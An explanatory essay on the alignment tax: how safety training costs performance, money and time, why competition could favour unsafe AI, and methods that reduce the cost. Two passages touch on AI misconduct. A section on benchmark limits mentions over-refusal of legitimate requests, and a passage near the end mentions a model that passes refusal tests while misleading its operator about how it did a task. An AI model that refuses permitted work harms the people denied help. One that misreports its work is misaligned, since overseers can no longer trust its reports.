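# The alignment tax: what it costs to make AI safe, and the case for government policy as a backstop

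## What the alignment tax is and why it could put unsafe AI first

The alignment tax, also called the safety tax, is the extra money or time an aligned AI system requires, or the performance it loses, compared with an otherwise similar unaligned one. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI risk, caution that the word "tax" can mislead because the tax may include developers' hours, computing power or a weaker product as well as money.

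The alignment tax matters because companies and countries compete to build AI. If one developer takes on the tax and its rivals don't, the rivals will have a better, cheaper or earlier product. The first transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) may then come from them. How worrying this is depends on how large the tax is and whether anything can make the rivals take it on too.

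### Aligned systems and how developers train them

Researchers use "aligned" in more than one sense. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, calls a system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Such a system can still make mistakes through misunderstanding or lack of skill. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) use a broader definition, under which an aligned assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. They acknowledge that these qualities can conflict, for example when a user wants help with something that would hurt other people.

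An AI system is unaligned if it falls short of whichever standard of alignment applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, uses "misalignment" to mean an AI's tendency to act against human intentions, values or norms, and leaves open whether those humans are developers, users or society at large. The alignment tax depends on the standard chosen, and is lower for a model that only has to follow instructions than for one that must also recognise and decline dangerous ones.

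Developers train these models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, takes the most computing power. During pretraining, a model learns patterns from a huge body of data. A language model does this by predicting the next piece of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on extra data, to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of fine-tuning that rewards the model based on human judgements of its answers.

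*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3, a pretrained language model, to produce the InstructGPT models. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the first model until its answers scored well with the reward model. Safety training, which aims to make a model refuse harmful requests or pursue what its developers intend, often uses the same procedure.

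A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare different models or versions of the same model. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains models that are among the most capable at the time.

### Three taxes and three ways to lose a competition

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, sorts the costs by what a developer gives up. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* he defines a performance tax as the amount by which the aligned model falls below its baseline, the model without the safety measure, on some capability. The tax attaches to particular tasks, so a model can lose at translation while it gains at following instructions. (Leike also shows how to restate such a loss as extra computing cost.)

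A development tax is the staff, computing power and money that go into aligning a model. His rough guess for InstructGPT is 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Most of that effort would have been similar for a model ten times larger or smaller, so the tax could shrink as a share of development cost as models grow. In practice, though, an expensive model tends to justify a bigger alignment team.

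A time-to-deployment tax, an idea Leike credits to Richard Ngo, is the calendar time that safety work adds before anyone uses the model. The human-feedback steps took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, they took about three, with data and code to reuse. He warns against assuming this time will keep falling, because at some point the tasks become so hard that people struggle to judge the answers, and the same techniques stop working.

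Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had earlier made a similar division, but started from what lets one AI system beat another. He illustrated it with three imagined futures, which he did not present as forecasts.

| What the developer gives up | Kind of tax | Kind of competitiveness at stake | Future in which it counts most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the system's work | Performance | Performance: how well the system does the relevant tasks beside its rivals | Powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and the best AI advice wins |
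| Staff, computing power, money | Development | Cost: how little the system costs to build or run | AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades, and the designs with the best mix of cost and performance prevail |
| Calendar time | Time-to-deployment | Date: how soon the system exists | One system improves so fast that whoever owns it gains a decisive advantage |

The lists match closely but measure different things. Leike compares an aligned model with an unaligned version of the same model, while Kokotajlo compares a system with whatever its rivals have. The two comparisons differ by the lead, which is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in capability. A developer six months ahead can spend four months on alignment and still arrive first, but a developer two months ahead can't. In Kokotajlo's fast future, a project whose system is twice as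 capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer. Extra computing power used when running the model also counts towards Leike's performance tax, whereas Kokotajlo would enter it under cost.

Whether a safety method is competitive therefore depends on the kind of competition it faces. Kokotajlo's example is value learning, the attempt to train state-of-the-art AI to have human values. He thinks it would be slow to get right but cheap to run, so it would suit a gradual economic takeover but fail in a sprint to build AI first. He adds that competition without time pressure is also dangerous, because designs that drop everything humans care about would have decades to displace the others. He tentatively hopes for a moderate race to build AI first, slow enough to allow alignment work but too fast for those designs to displace the rest.

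A performance tax can be nearly harmless. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research inside a company, where there are no customers to lose. If that research would take computing power worth 1 percent of the next model's development cost, a tax of 1,000 percent raises the figure to 11 percent, which a developer might well accept. Leike adds that the tax on the next model's own performance must not be much higher than on the current one, or the losses compound from one generation to the next.

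### From no tax to a total tax

The LessWrong entry describes two limiting cases. With no tax, alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With a total tax, alignment destroys all performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system. The entry says the real tax probably lies somewhere in between.

"No tax" needs a stricter definition than theirs. An alignment method could leave every benchmark score intact and still take a year, and that delay would decide a race to deploy first. The temptation to skip alignment disappears only when the performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes are all zero. If the tax is total, meaning that no aligned version can be built at all, a law that requires alignment amounts to a ban.

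The performance tax can also fall below zero, because alignment sometimes improves the product. That possibility appeared in some of the first measurements.

### How the idea reached machine learning

The worry was first about development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability, requires extra code, extra testing and some work that a team can't do the fastest way. He estimated that a careful project would take longer than one that cuts every corner by at least 50% or two years, whichever is less.

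Christiano made the tax central to a wider plan in his 2019 talk "Current work in AI alignment", given at an effective altruism conference. His post *AI alignment landscape* presents the talk's main diagram, which divides the task of making AI go well into smaller problems, including alignment, making AI competent, and coping with its effects on society. The diagram applies the tax only to alignment. Every developer already wants the ordinary engineering that makes a system work better.

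The term entered machine-learning papers in 2021, when Askell and colleagues used it in a subsection headed "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". They tested a mild intervention, placing fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before each task, and compared models of many sizes with and without this text. On two programming tests, the smaller models did worse with the text, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), did better. On a language test called Lambada, the text caused a small loss that hardly varied with model size. They warned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

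Three months later, Ouyang and colleagues found that, after RLHF, their models scored below GPT-3 on several benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this loss an alignment tax. Mixing some of the original pretraining data back into the RLHF process removed most of it. They also noted that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

Many researchers have since narrowed the term to lost performance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a subtraction:

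Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here Φ is the score on a general set of tests, θ_pre is the pretrained model, and θ_safe is the same model after safety training. A positive result means that safety training lowered the score. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" brings. This builds an empirical claim into the definition, and the claim is doubtful. Leike reports that alignment fine-tuning has sometimes raised benchmark scores, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the capability loss as partly recoverable and sometimes negative.

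The subtraction leaves out money and time, which both matter in judging the danger of a race. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) rightly counts the complexity of implementing a method as well as the loss of capability. In the experiments behind *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, evaluation took 45 to 71 percent of the processor time for models with at least 3 billion parameters, but the measured burden covers only training and omits the work of finding failures to correct.

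The other weakness is the baseline. A careless rival wouldn't sell a raw pretrained model, because customers don't want one. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time, so the instruction-following part of alignment paid for itself. But Ouyang and colleagues report that their models usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. The tax that matters in a race comes from safety measures customers don't ask for, such as refusals, monitoring and months of testing. The right baseline is therefore a rival's model that has been fully trained to be helpful but lacks those measures.

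### The argument that unsafe AI could come first

The case for concern rests on four premises.

1. An aligned system costs more than an unaligned system of the same kind, in performance, money or time.
2. Several developers can build the technology.
3. Arriving first pays, in profit, market share or power that latecomers can't easily win back.
4. If an unaligned system goes badly wrong, the harm falls on everyone, including developers who paid for alignment.

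Even a developer that accepts all this has reason not to pay the tax. If it pays, it falls behind and is still not safe, since a rival's system can do the damage. If it doesn't pay, it keeps its place and bears only a fraction of the harm it risks. Every developer might prefer a world in which all of them pay, yet each might refuse to pay alone. The first transformative AI would then probably come from one that refused. This could happen even if no developer were reckless or wanted a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase "race to the bottom" for the general pattern, in which competitors cut safety precautions step by step to gain an advantage.

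Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. He notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the example is only suggestive. He thinks even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive for models that customers access through a programming interface, because they can easily switch suppliers.

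The argument assumes that aligned AI is more expensive, slower to develop or less capable than unaligned AI. Researchers can test this by comparing models' scores before and after safety training, and by measuring the cost of safeguards on models in use and the delay that safety work adds. Better methods can reduce these disadvantages, and if the total is near zero, the argument fails.

Assessing the premises about several developers and the rewards of arriving first requires studying how many rivals there are, how long the leader's lead is, and how much of the prize goes to the winner. Formal models of races show how the outcome changes with these quantities. But even a lone developer would be tempted to release an unaligned model. As Leike points out, a weaker model is worth less to customers even without a rival, and each day of delay loses sales to anyone who would have paid for the unaligned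 version.

The race to AGI differs from ordinary product development because the harm from failure is shared. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the two cases. A company that tests a normal product for safety loses some time, and at worst its investment and reputation. In a race to AGI, the same testing helps determine whether the result has positive value or brings ruin far beyond the company. The developer and its staff are among the possible victims, so they have a selfish reason to accept the alignment tax. How strong that reason is depends on what they expect rivals to do. If a rival will build the unaligned system regardless, a careful developer that holds back loses its position and prevents little harm.

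The conclusion can also be tested directly against the record. If frontier developers have voluntarily carried large safety costs for years, one of the premises is weaker than it looks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues instead that developers minimise the tax, and cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as evidence. A closed team is weak evidence by itself, since a company can move the same work elsewhere.

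### Reducing the tax or getting it paid

Christiano distinguishes two responses, one of which is to reduce the tax. Researchers can improve algorithms that are already easy to align until they are competitive, or find ways to align algorithms that are already competitive.

The other response is to get developers to pay the tax. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists two ways to do this: persuading individual developers and helping groups of them coordinate. Policy is part of this response. The newsletter summary below *AI alignment landscape* gives a similar account of Christiano's diagram, in which some strategy and policy work improves the ability to pay technical taxes and some deals with the effects of AI on the world.

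Law has an advantage over persuasion because it can bind every competing developer equally, so that none loses its position by complying. Leike writes that companies in a highly competitive market can't sustain significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces universal standards. A law that did this would leave the tax as large as before but remove the reward for skipping it. However, several developers can build the technology, and not all of them are in one country, so any that the law missed would gain an advantage over the rest. This second response therefore depends on whether existing law reaches far enough and whether states could extend it across borders.

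The two responses support each other. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that developers are more likely to implement a safety technique when its tax is low, and the same is probably true of legislators deciding whether to require one. But research may not bring the tax to zero, and in a close race even a small tax may decide who arrives first. A law can't supply an alignment method that nobody has invented, but it can serve as a backstop once the adequate method with the lowest tax is known and some developers are still unwilling to accept that tax.

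## Measuring what safety training does to performance

Safety training can change a model's performance on tasks unrelated to safety. To measure this effect, researchers give the same tests to a safety-trained model and a baseline, then subtract one score from the other. Much of the disagreement between published results comes from the choice of baseline and tests, and some of the reported differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

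### From two scores to a tax

A researcher first chooses a baseline. It can be the pretrained model, the same model just before safety training, or a helpful-only model, which has had all the training that makes it useful but none that makes it decline requests.

The choice of baseline can determine whether safety training appears to help or hurt performance. Suppose the pretrained model scores 60 on some test, the helpful-only model 70, and the finished, safety-trained model 66. The alignment tax is −6 points (a gain) when measured against the pretrained model, but 4 points when measured against the helpful-only model. The comparison with the helpful-only model is the one that matters when developers are racing each other.

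The model just before the safety stage is the most convenient baseline, since anyone can download an open model, train it further and test it before and after. But that model may already have had some safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* refers to the pretrained model in its formula, but its experiments start from the "Instruct" versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 (7 and 8 billion parameters). The makers of those models had already trained them to follow instructions and refuse some requests, so the experiments measure the performance lost to additional safety training.

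The next step is to choose the tasks and do the subtraction for each one. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reasoning model before safety training as the baseline and counts any gain as a tax of zero. That is reasonable if the only concern is lost performance, but it hides gains. Averaging these figures over several noisy tests also includes chance losses without the chance gains that would offset them, so a method with no effect appears to carry a small tax.

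Finally, the researcher has to ask whether the difference could be chance. AIME24, a popular set of 30 competition maths problems, moves in steps of 3.33 points, one per problem. A fall from 40 to 30 percent is three problems. For two scores p₁ and p₂, written as fractions, on a test of n questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

and a difference of less than about twice this is hard to tell from luck. For the AIME24 example it comes to 12 points, so the 10-point loss proves little. On a test of 500 questions it would be 3 points, and the same loss would be clear. Since both models answer the same questions, a researcher who looks at which individual answers changed can do somewhat better than this formula. On the other hand, the formula ignores luck in the training itself, which only a repeat of the whole run would reveal.

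*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16 percent of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Converting a lost score into computing cost

A company can't tell from a four-point loss how much it would have to spend. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggests restating the loss as the extra computing power the aligned model needs per use to match the baseline's score. If it needs T percent more, the tax is T percent.

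One way to use the extra computing power is to have the model answer several times and keep the best answer. If the aligned model always needs the best of two answers to match the baseline's single answer, it uses twice the computing power, which is a 100 percent tax. In Leike's other example, the model needs the best of four answers on 10 percent of tasks, and he calculates the tax as 4 times 10 percent, or 40 percent.

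Whether that is right depends on whether the first answer counts as one of the four. Suppose the baseline produces 100 answers for 100 tasks. The aligned model also gives one answer to each task, but ten of its answers aren't good enough. If it discards those ten and writes four new answers for each of those tasks, it has produced 100 + 40 = 140 answers, and the tax is 40 percent. If the first answer counts among the four, it writes only three more for each of the ten tasks, which makes 130 answers and a tax of 30 percent. In the second case, the tax is the share of tasks that need extra answers multiplied by (n − 1), where n is the total number of answers for each of those tasks. The 100 percent tax for the best of two follows the same rule, since 1 × (2 − 1) = 1, so 30 percent is the consistent figure.

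The conversion shows that a drop in percentage points is a poor guide to the size of the tax. Suppose a checker always recognises a correct answer, and each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time then reaches 99 percent with two attempts, because 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and a model that succeeds 50 percent of the time reaches 75 percent. Falls from 99 to 90 percent and from 75 to 50 percent are therefore both 100 percent taxes, since each takes twice as many attempts to make up, although the first is 9 points and the second is 25.

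Recovering the score on real tasks takes more computing power than this conversion implies, because picking the best answer also uses computing power and attempts at the same problem tend to fail together. If safety training has destroyed a skill, or if the model refuses every time, no number of attempts will restore the score, so the conversion gives no finite answer.

### The measurements of 2021 and 2022

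The sample conversations that Askell and colleagues used helped large models at programming and hurt small ones, but these results are weak evidence about safety training. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, so we can't learn much from the experiment about how much refusals reduce performance. And on the Lambada language test, the formatting of the question changed the score much more than the conversations did.

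Ouyang and colleagues measured the cost of actual training. These are their scores for the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, when each test question came with a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF alone | After RLHF with pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
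| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

RLHF alone lowered the model's reading comprehension score by 18 points and its translation score by a third, but raised its RTE score. For the remedy in the last column, the researchers used eight times as many pretraining examples as RLHF training episodes. They also tried strengthening the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, but on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a hundred times the usual penalty didn't restore the lost scores.

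Adding pretraining data looks like a less complete remedy when the questions come without worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 then scored 27.5, the model after RLHF alone scored 13.1, and the model with pretraining data scored 15.2, so most of the loss remained. The measured tax on this skill is about 12 points without worked examples and 2 points with them.

A month later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked whether alignment training compromises a large model's capabilities and answered with "an almost-categorical no". They averaged scores over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. After RLHF, their small models scored much worse, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better on questions without worked examples and the same on questions with them. Programming scores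 followed the same pattern, but the gains were modest, and putting sample text in front of the original model worked slightly better than RLHF.

Bai and colleagues concluded that studying alignment only in small models could mislead researchers about large ones. They also qualified their own result, noting that the training data may have suited large models best because they had collected the human feedback using 52-billion-parameter models.

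A large model can escape the alignment tax, but size alone doesn't guarantee it. Before the researchers mixed in pretraining data, InstructGPT lost 10.8 points on SQuADv2 at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. The largest model also lost the most on translation. Its HellaSwag score fell too until they added that data, although Bai and colleagues' large models improved on the same test.

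### Reasoning models

Since late 2024 developers have released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how safety training affects their reasoning. The study used three open models with 32 billion parameters (s1.1, LIMO and a DeepSeek model), all built from the same base model. Each was trained on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the set five times.

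They compared two sets of training data. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, the working is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal follows. In SafeChain, which another team had made, the model reasons at length about the request before it responds. To measure safety, they put 1,000 unseen harmful questions to each model and had an automatic judge count the harmful answers. To measure reasoning, they used AIME24, MATH500 (500 maths problems) and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test at PhD level. The results for s1.1, in percent, were:

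| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1 reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training had made the model far more likely to give harmful answers. Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated these answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, more than reasoning training had added. Safety training with SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points.

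The DirectRefusal loss is far too large to be chance, but the SafeChain loss is less certain. It is three problems on AIME24 and, by the formula above, about one and a half standard errors on GPQA. It exceeds two standard errors only on MATH500, and only slightly. All three scores fell, so the loss is probably real, but 7.1 is a rough estimate of it.

Huang and colleagues report only GPQA scores for the other two models. DirectRefusal lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 15.2 points and LIMO's by 14.6. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 1.0 point, which is two questions on a test of this size. It lowered LIMO's score by 8.1 points, and LIMO's rate of harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. This loss of accuracy with no gain in safety is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning and safety trade off at some fixed rate.

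The evidence is too weak to support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. They used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning might behave differently. The training data consisted entirely of harmful questions, with no maths problems to help the model maintain its reasoning ability. The whole procedure took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors. The experiment shows how much a crude form of safety training reduces performance. A small team adapting an open model might well use something similar, but a frontier developer has strong reasons to use a better method.

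Work published in 2026 mostly accepts that careless safety training damages reasoning but argues that the damage is avoidable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews the follow-up studies, one of which found that safety data with shorter reasoning gives a better balance of safety and ability. Short reasoning alone can't explain this result, since DirectRefusal has extremely short reasoning and did the most damage. Sun and colleagues make the strongest claim. They train on safety and reasoning together, and report no loss of general reasoning on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. However, they were evaluating their own method, and their result contrasts with *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, which found in 2025 that earlier remedies still left a slight loss.

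Reasoning can also make a model less safe. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3, a family of small models whose users can switch written reasoning on or off. The comparison is unusually clean because the parameters stay the same. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe answers rose at all four sizes they tested, for example from 31.7 to 40.8 percent at 1.7 billion parameters and from 18.3 to 20.0 percent at 8 billion. In a separate case study on a model with 3 billion parameters, they reduced unsafe output with only 30 training prompts and kept most of the model's accuracy in maths.

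These studies don't establish a single figure for the tax, but they make it hard to argue that safety training necessarily weakens a model's reasoning.

### Why safety training might erase other skills

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of parameters. Safety training adjusts those parameters to make refusals more likely, but its examples of harmful questions and refusals don't show which parameter values the model needs for French or algebra. If the adjustment disrupts those values, the model loses some of its skill in those subjects, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

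*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* gives the idea a precise form. Training tries to lower a "loss", a number that measures how badly the model does on its training examples. The gradient of the loss, written g, is the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest, so each training step moves the parameters a small distance η the opposite way. A step of safety training is therefore −η g_safe. To a first approximation, this step changes the model's loss on some other skill, say maths, by

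change in maths loss ≈ −η ⟨g_maths, g_safe⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of the two gradients. When it is positive, the gradients point in broadly the same direction, and safety training makes the model slightly better at maths. When it is zero, they are at right angles, and safety training leaves maths unchanged. When it is negative, they oppose each other, and the maths loss rises with every step, which is the suspected source of the tax. The formula suggests removing the part of each safety step that conflicts with maths. But it only holds for small steps, and thousands of them can add up to damage that the approximation doesn't capture.

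Some of the earlier results fit this account well. Mixing pretraining data back in restored most of InstructGPT's lost scores, as one would expect if the model had been forgetting what it learned from that data. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek reasoning model, and the DeepSeek model was the one that SafeChain hardly harmed. Huang and colleagues conjecture that safety data disturbs a model less when it resembles what the model already writes. Bai and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are less prone to forgetting, which may help explain why theirs kept their skills.

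Forgetting can't be the only cause. When Askell and colleagues placed their sample conversations before a task, the smaller models did worse even though their parameters hadn't changed. The researchers think the extra text confused them. Some lost points may also come from the way tests mark answers. Bai and colleagues observe that RLHF narrows the range of things a model is likely to write, so a test that expects a rigid format may score the model unfairly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* lists poor training data, badly calibrated refusals and unsuitable training settings as other possible causes. The cause matters to anyone trying to remove the tax, because a developer has to prevent forgetting during training but needs a better test to fix a format mismatch.

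### How a correct subtraction can still mislead

InstructGPT is the best-known example of an alignment tax, but its baseline is GPT-3, which a careless rival would not sell. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data. The drop in translation and reading scores therefore comes mainly from teaching the model to follow instructions, and is little evidence of how much training a model to refuse requests lowers its performance.

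Bai and colleagues come closer with an experiment on preference models, which serve as the reward model in RLHF by scoring an assistant's answers. They gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training these models and tested how well each could still identify the more helpful of two answers. Accuracy fell by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion. This suggests a modest loss of performance for large models, though the experiment measured the preference models and not the assistants they help to train.

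Comparing two released models is a less reliable method, because they usually differ in much besides safety. Latif and colleagues compared two branches of the open model OLMo 3, one trained to reason at length and the other as an ordinary assistant. In one test, the reasoning branch gave unsafe answers to 7.6 percent of requests, and the ordinary branch to 3.9 percent. But the developers had used different data and objectives for each branch, so Latif and colleagues do not attribute the difference to reasoning.

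The tests cover a narrow part of what people do with a model. Classification and question answering, which are common in benchmarks because computers can mark them, made up about 18 percent of the requests OpenAI's customers sent at the time of InstructGPT, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57 percent. A lower score on SQuADv2 might therefore not affect most of those customers. Benchmarks are at least as likely to miss a loss that does affect users. If safety training makes a model refuse a chemist's legitimate question about toxic solvents, the chemist is worse off, but the model's score in competition maths is unchanged. Over-refusal needs its own tests, as do the refusals that separate filters cause once a model is in use.

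Old benchmarks can also hide a loss in performance because the best models all get similar scores on them. Ulurmak and Kurban report an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning they no longer distinguish well between the leading models. A safety-trained model that matches its baseline on such a benchmark may still do worse on harder tasks.

Researchers are also limited to the models they can get hold of. Most of the recent experiments use open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, while frontier models are larger and have been through far more elaborate training. It isn't clear whether this makes the tax look larger or smaller than it is. Small models exaggerated the tax in the work of Askell and colleagues and of Bai and colleagues, but testing only a small InstructGPT model would have understated the largest one's loss on SQuADv2.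 Sun and colleagues did include a very large model, which helps with size but doesn't settle what happens when a company works on safety for months, alongside everything else it trains into a model. In the fairest test, a frontier developer would score its finished model against a helpful-only version of the same model and publish both results.

Last, nearly all of the work on reasoning models treats alignment as refusing harmful requests. Huang and colleagues illustrate their experiment with a request for the f-word in Spanish, which they class as harmful. The original model reasoned at length and found the word. After SafeChain training, the model didn't refuse either, but it failed to find the word. After DirectRefusal training, it declined. Refusing such a request is a small part of trying to do what an operator wants, and in some settings it isn't part of that at all. A model could pass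 every refusal test and still mislead its operator about how it had carried out a task. Training a model not to mislead its operator may reduce its performance more or less than training it to refuse, and experiments on refusal don't measure that difference.

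## Choosing safety methods that cost less performance

A developer can try to lower the performance tax at any stage of training, from choosing the pretraining data to blending the aligned model with its predecessor after safety training. Late methods take little compute to try because they start from a model the developer already has. Early methods may need a new pretraining run, but they can stop a model from learning something dangerous.

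### Averaging the models before and after alignment

InstructGPT's developers recovered most of the lost scores by mixing pretraining data back into training, but people who adapt someone else's open model often can't get that data. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared remedies that don't need it. They had a small open model, OpenLLaMA-3B, write several answers to each prompt, then trained it on the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

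The remedy with the best balance was also one of the simplest. If θ₀ is the model before this training and θ the model after it, the averaged model is

θ_avg = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

where α is between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which by this formula keeps only a fifth of the change that alignment made to each parameter. Their explanation is that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, so a mixture is less likely to fail on all of them at once. This should work best in the network's early layers, where skills such as representing words serve every task. Averaging those layers alone did improve both the reward and the other scores. A refined version splits the network into three blocks and searches for the best α for each.

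The refined version improved Zephyr-7B-β, an open model that its makers had already aligned. A GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's 9.3 percent of the time, up from 8.1 percent, and its scores rose from 37.5 to 38.9 on reading comprehension and from 36.6 to 37.2 on translation. Both models are aligned, so the figures don't show how much of the original loss was recovered, and Lin and colleagues say their method does not fully eliminate the tax. "Alignment" here also means writing answers that a judge prefers, and averaging is less suitable for refusals.

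### Steering safety training away from other skills

Safety training damages a skill when its gradient opposes the gradient for that skill. Orthogonal gradient projection, the method proposed in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, removes the overlap while training is under way. The developer picks a few small datasets to represent general ability and computes the gradient of the model's loss on each. A standard procedure turns these gradients into directions of length one at right angles to each other, which form the columns of a matrix U. The method then changes every safety step to

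g̃_safe = g_safe − U(Uᵀ g_safe)

θ ← θ − η g̃_safe

The product Uᵀ g_safe measures how far the safety gradient points along each protected direction, and the subtraction removes that component. Suppose a model has two parameters, a safety gradient of (3, 4) and one protected direction, (1, 0). The projected gradient is (0, 4), so safety training changes only the second parameter. The protected directions shift as the model changes, so the developer has to recompute them every few steps.

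The researchers applied two rounds of safety training to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the first the model imitated safe answers, and in the second it learned from pairs of better and worse ones. They compared projection with averaging and with mixing in general training data. These are some of the scores, with higher numbers better:

| Model | Handling harmful requests (StrongReject) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Robustness to altered wording (AdvGLUE) |
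|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 77.6 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 66.9 |
| With averaging | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 72.3 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| With projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 72.4 |

Ordinary safety training lowered the model's instruction-following score by 12 points. Projection restored nearly all of those points without reducing safety on harmful requests, while averaging restored about two-thirds of them and lowered the safety score by 22 points. After projection, the model still scored 5 points below its starting score on AdvGLUE, and its knowledge score was lower than after ordinary safety training.

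The paper's headline result, a rise in "average gain" from 34.0 to 42.7 percent, makes projection look better than these scores do. The figure averages the percentage changes on ten tests, so a small change on a test with very low scores can shift it a lot. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the original model got 3.3 percent right, the model after ordinary safety training 0.5 percent, and the projected model 3.0 percent. SimpleQA alone accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. The researchers advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

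Projection also takes longer than ordinary safety training. In one comparison, ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, projection 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general data 4 hours 5 minutes. A developer who uses projection therefore accepts a higher development tax to reduce the performance tax, which is worthwhile at this scale. More seriously, projection protects only the abilities the developer thought to include in the reference data. When that data covered helpfulness alone, the SimpleQA score recovered only to 1.9 percent, compared with 3.2 percent with data on truthfulness.

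### Rewarding a model for reasoning about safety

Huang and colleagues used crude refusal training, which badly damaged the reasoning of the models they tested. Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², instead uses reinforcement learning and trains on safety alongside maths, code and general questions.

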